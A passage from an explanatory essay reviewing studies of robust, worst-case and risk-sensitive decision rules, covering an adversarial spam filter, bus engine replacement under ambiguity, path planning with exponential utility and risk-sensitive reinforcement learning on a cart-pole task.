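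The filter had an accurate prior about the spammer, though, because Naveiro and colleagues simulated him themselves and set his gains, costs and taste for risk at the averages of the distributions the filter used for them. They did give him a strong advantage by letting him know how likely the filter was to catch each version of a message. The experiment therefore shows that an accurate prior about an attacker helps a defender a lot, but not how often a real defender would have one.

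### When the attacker is modelled wrongly

Naveiro and colleagues then gave the spammer mistaken estimates of his chance of being caught, which the filter was not designed for. Its accuracy stayed above 87% in every version. They also compared it with a filter based on ordinary game theory, which assumes that both sides know this estimate exactly. The two did about equally well when the spammer's estimate was close to the assumed one. When it was far off, the filter with a wide distribution did better. However, a wide distribution lowered accuracy when the spammer behaved as expected.

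This is encouraging, but it tests only one kind of mistake. A spammer may have different aims, use a different trick, or not attack at all. In the made-up example, suppose the filter assumes that spammers add "meeting" to 99% of their "prize" messages. It gives a message with "prize" alone only a 23% chance of being spam, and delivers it. If spammers aren't altering their messages, the filter lets through 30% of all spam, which the ordinary filter would have caught. Wrongly expecting an attack can therefore make an agent less safe, not just more cautious.

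Computing power also limits which attacks the filter can consider. A spammer who can add or remove any of 54 words can produce about 18 quadrillion versions of a message. The filter therefore considers only attacks that add one or two words, so it ignores the possibility that a spammer adds three. The defender who gave a watcher zero probability had the same problem. Even for the attacks it considered, the filter's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 84.1% when it sampled only a tenth of the possible original messages.

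### Worst-case planning for a bus fleet

Most uncertainty doesn't come from an attacker. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) studies a standard problem in economics, in which the manager of a bus fleet decides each month whether to service a bus or replace its engine. Servicing costs more the further the bus has gone on its current engine, while a replacement has a fixed cost and resets the mileage to zero. The manager has records of past mileage but doesn't know the true probabilities of future mileage.

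The plug-in rule uses the estimated probabilities as if they were exact. A robust rule optimises for the worst case among all distributions that can't be rejected from the records at a chosen confidence level. These are the distributions whose relative entropy from the estimate is within a limit, which rises with the confidence level. At a level of 0.95, the chance that a bus goes 10,000 miles or more in a month rises from 1.2% under the estimate to 2.5% in the worst case.

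Unexpectedly, a more cautious manager keeps old engines longer. For a bus at 75,000 miles, the manager chooses servicing 25% of the time under the plug-in rule, 33% under the robust rule for level 0.50, and 43% under the robust rule for level 0.95. The reason is presumably that a new engine is a worse purchase if hard driving will soon wear it out.

Blesch and Eisenhauer simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months. They took the true probabilities from the worst cases of the same family of sets used to build the robust rules, and varied how severe the worst case was. The plug-in rule necessarily performed best when the estimate had no error, and it still performed best when the error was moderate. The 0.50 rule did better than the plug-in rule once the truth was the worst case for a level above about 0.2, and the 0.95 rule did so above about 0.5. When the truth was the worst case for level 0.95,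 the plug-in rule did about 14% worse than its user would have predicted. This doesn't measure how much the user would have gained by switching to a robust rule.

A threshold of 0.2 favours robust rules less strongly than it seems to. The confidence level is roughly the chance that the set contains the truth, so the truth lies outside the 0.2 set about four times in five. But the robust rule is sure to win there only if the error is also in the most harmful direction, which is the direction the researchers chose in this test. Sampling error can go either way, and the records may just as well overstate how hard the buses will be driven.

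In another test, they instead spread the true distributions evenly over all the possibilities, drew 100 samples of 55 monthly records from each, and applied every rule to the samples. The best rule then depended on how they combined the results.

| Standard | Best confidence level |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-case performance | 0.36 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.1 |
| Highest average, with all distributions weighted equally | 0 (the plug-in rule) |

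The plug-in rule came last by the worst-case standard, so someone who wants a guarantee gains from using a robust rule. But the best level by that standard was still far below 0.95. One likely reason is that the robust rules allow the probabilities to be at their worst separately at each mileage, whereas in this test the same probabilities applied to every bus. As with the rectangular sets in choices over time, the rules guard against combinations that can't happen.

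### What the plug-in rule leaves out

The plug-in rule is a poor substitute for a Bayesian, who wouldn't treat an estimate from 55 records as certain. We can measure the difference with a simpler example from Blesch and Eisenhauer. A player draws 50 balls from an urn, putting each one back, and guesses what share of the balls in the urn are black. She loses the square of her error. Her guess has to be a weighted average of the black share in her sample and one half.

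| Weight on the sample | Largest expected loss | Expected loss averaged over all shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plug-in) | 0.0050 | 0.0033 |
| 0.96 (best on average) | 0.0046 | 0.0032 |
| 0.88 (best guarantee) | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |

A Bayesian who starts with every share equally likely uses the 0.96 weight. Her prior has the same effect as two extra balls in the sample, one of each colour. Her uncertainty alone gives her about a third of the worst-case improvement that the most cautious guess gives, and she also does better on average than the plug-in player.

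The guess with the best guarantee is also a Bayesian's guess, as Wald's theorem leads us to expect. The Bayesian's prior has the same effect as seeing about seven extra balls, half of them black. An experiment that compares a robust rule with a plug-in rule therefore exaggerates what an agent would gain by giving up expected utility, because part of the gain comes from having a prior.

### Exponential utility and the worst case on the road

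Another option is to give the agent a more risk-averse utility function and no adversary. *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty* (Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky, 2021) compares this design with worst-case planning. A vehicle knows the probability of each of four possible targets, but learns which one it must reach only after a fixed time. Until then it can move to a convenient waiting point.

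The average planner picks the point with the lowest expected remaining travel time. The worst-case planner picks the point that minimises the distance to the furthest target. The exponential planner minimises the average of exp(β × remaining time). As the identity for multiplier preferences implies, its waiting point is near the average planner's when β is small and moves towards the worst-case planner's as β grows. Qi and colleagues calculated every result from the stated probabilities, so nobody chose a disturbance.

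They also found that the exponential planner can be far from the best compromise between the average and the worst case, and that another waiting point may be better on both. The same is true of a planner that allows for limited errors in the target probabilities, although it came closer in their main example. An invented case with three equally likely targets shows how this can happen.

| Waiting point | Minutes to each target | Average | Worst | Equally bad certain time, with β = 1 |
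|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5 | 3.33 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 5.1 | 3.37 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Point A is better on average and in the worst case, but the exponential planner prefers B because A has a two-in-three chance of a long trip and B has only a one-in-three chance. Anyone who cares about the whole spread of outcomes can sensibly reject A. The finding is a reason for engineers not to use an exponential criterion as a substitute for balancing the average against the worst case, but it isn't evidence that the exponential planner's preferences are mistaken.

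Qi and colleagues also limited the chance of a long trip. In one example, the remaining trip could have at most a 25% chance of exceeding a set time. The best plan was to choose at random between two waiting points, with probabilities of 39% and 61%. An expected-utility maximiser would not need to randomise here. As with the cap on the chance of ruin, no utility function over travel times can replace the limit in every choice.

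### Balancing a pole of the wrong length

Unlike the vehicle's planner, which knew the probabilities, the programs that Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) tested in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* had to learn by trial and error. Each program learned to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a moving cart, and the researchers then tested it with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. Some programs maximised average reward, and others used exponential criteria that made them risk-averse or risk-seeking.

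At the training length, the programs' average rewards did not differ significantly. When the length changed, the risk-averse programs were steadier, measured by the average of their worst 10% of results. With one of the two learning methods, the ordinary program also needed 5,000 rounds of practice to match what the others learned in 2,000. A second task, swinging up a jointed arm, gave similar but weaker results. In that task, risk aversion helped the same method only when the change in length was small.

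The researchers chose the range of pole lengths in advance, and no adversary searched it for the length that would hurt a particular program most. Nobody had designed the risk-averse programs with pole length in mind, so the result is more informative than a test of a robust rule on its own worst case.

It is less clear that caution caused the improvement. Risk-loving programs also coped somewhat better than the ordinary ones, although less well than the risk-averse ones. Guarding against an adversary who worsens the odds can't explain that, since a risk-loving program acts as if someone were improving them. Part of the benefit may come from how an exponential criterion changes learning. Noorani and colleagues point out that such a criterion can speed it up.

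Noorani and colleagues' theorem limits the probability of a low reward when the changed world is within a given relative entropy of the training world. But in the usual version of the pole task, the cart and pole move without randomness, so a different pole length leads to movements that were impossible in training. The relative entropy is then infinite, and the theorem gives no useful limit. The programs therefore coped with a change that their imaginary adversary could never have made. Noorani and colleagues compared them only with ordinary learners, so the experiment doesn't show whether a program that planned for the worst pole length would have done even better.
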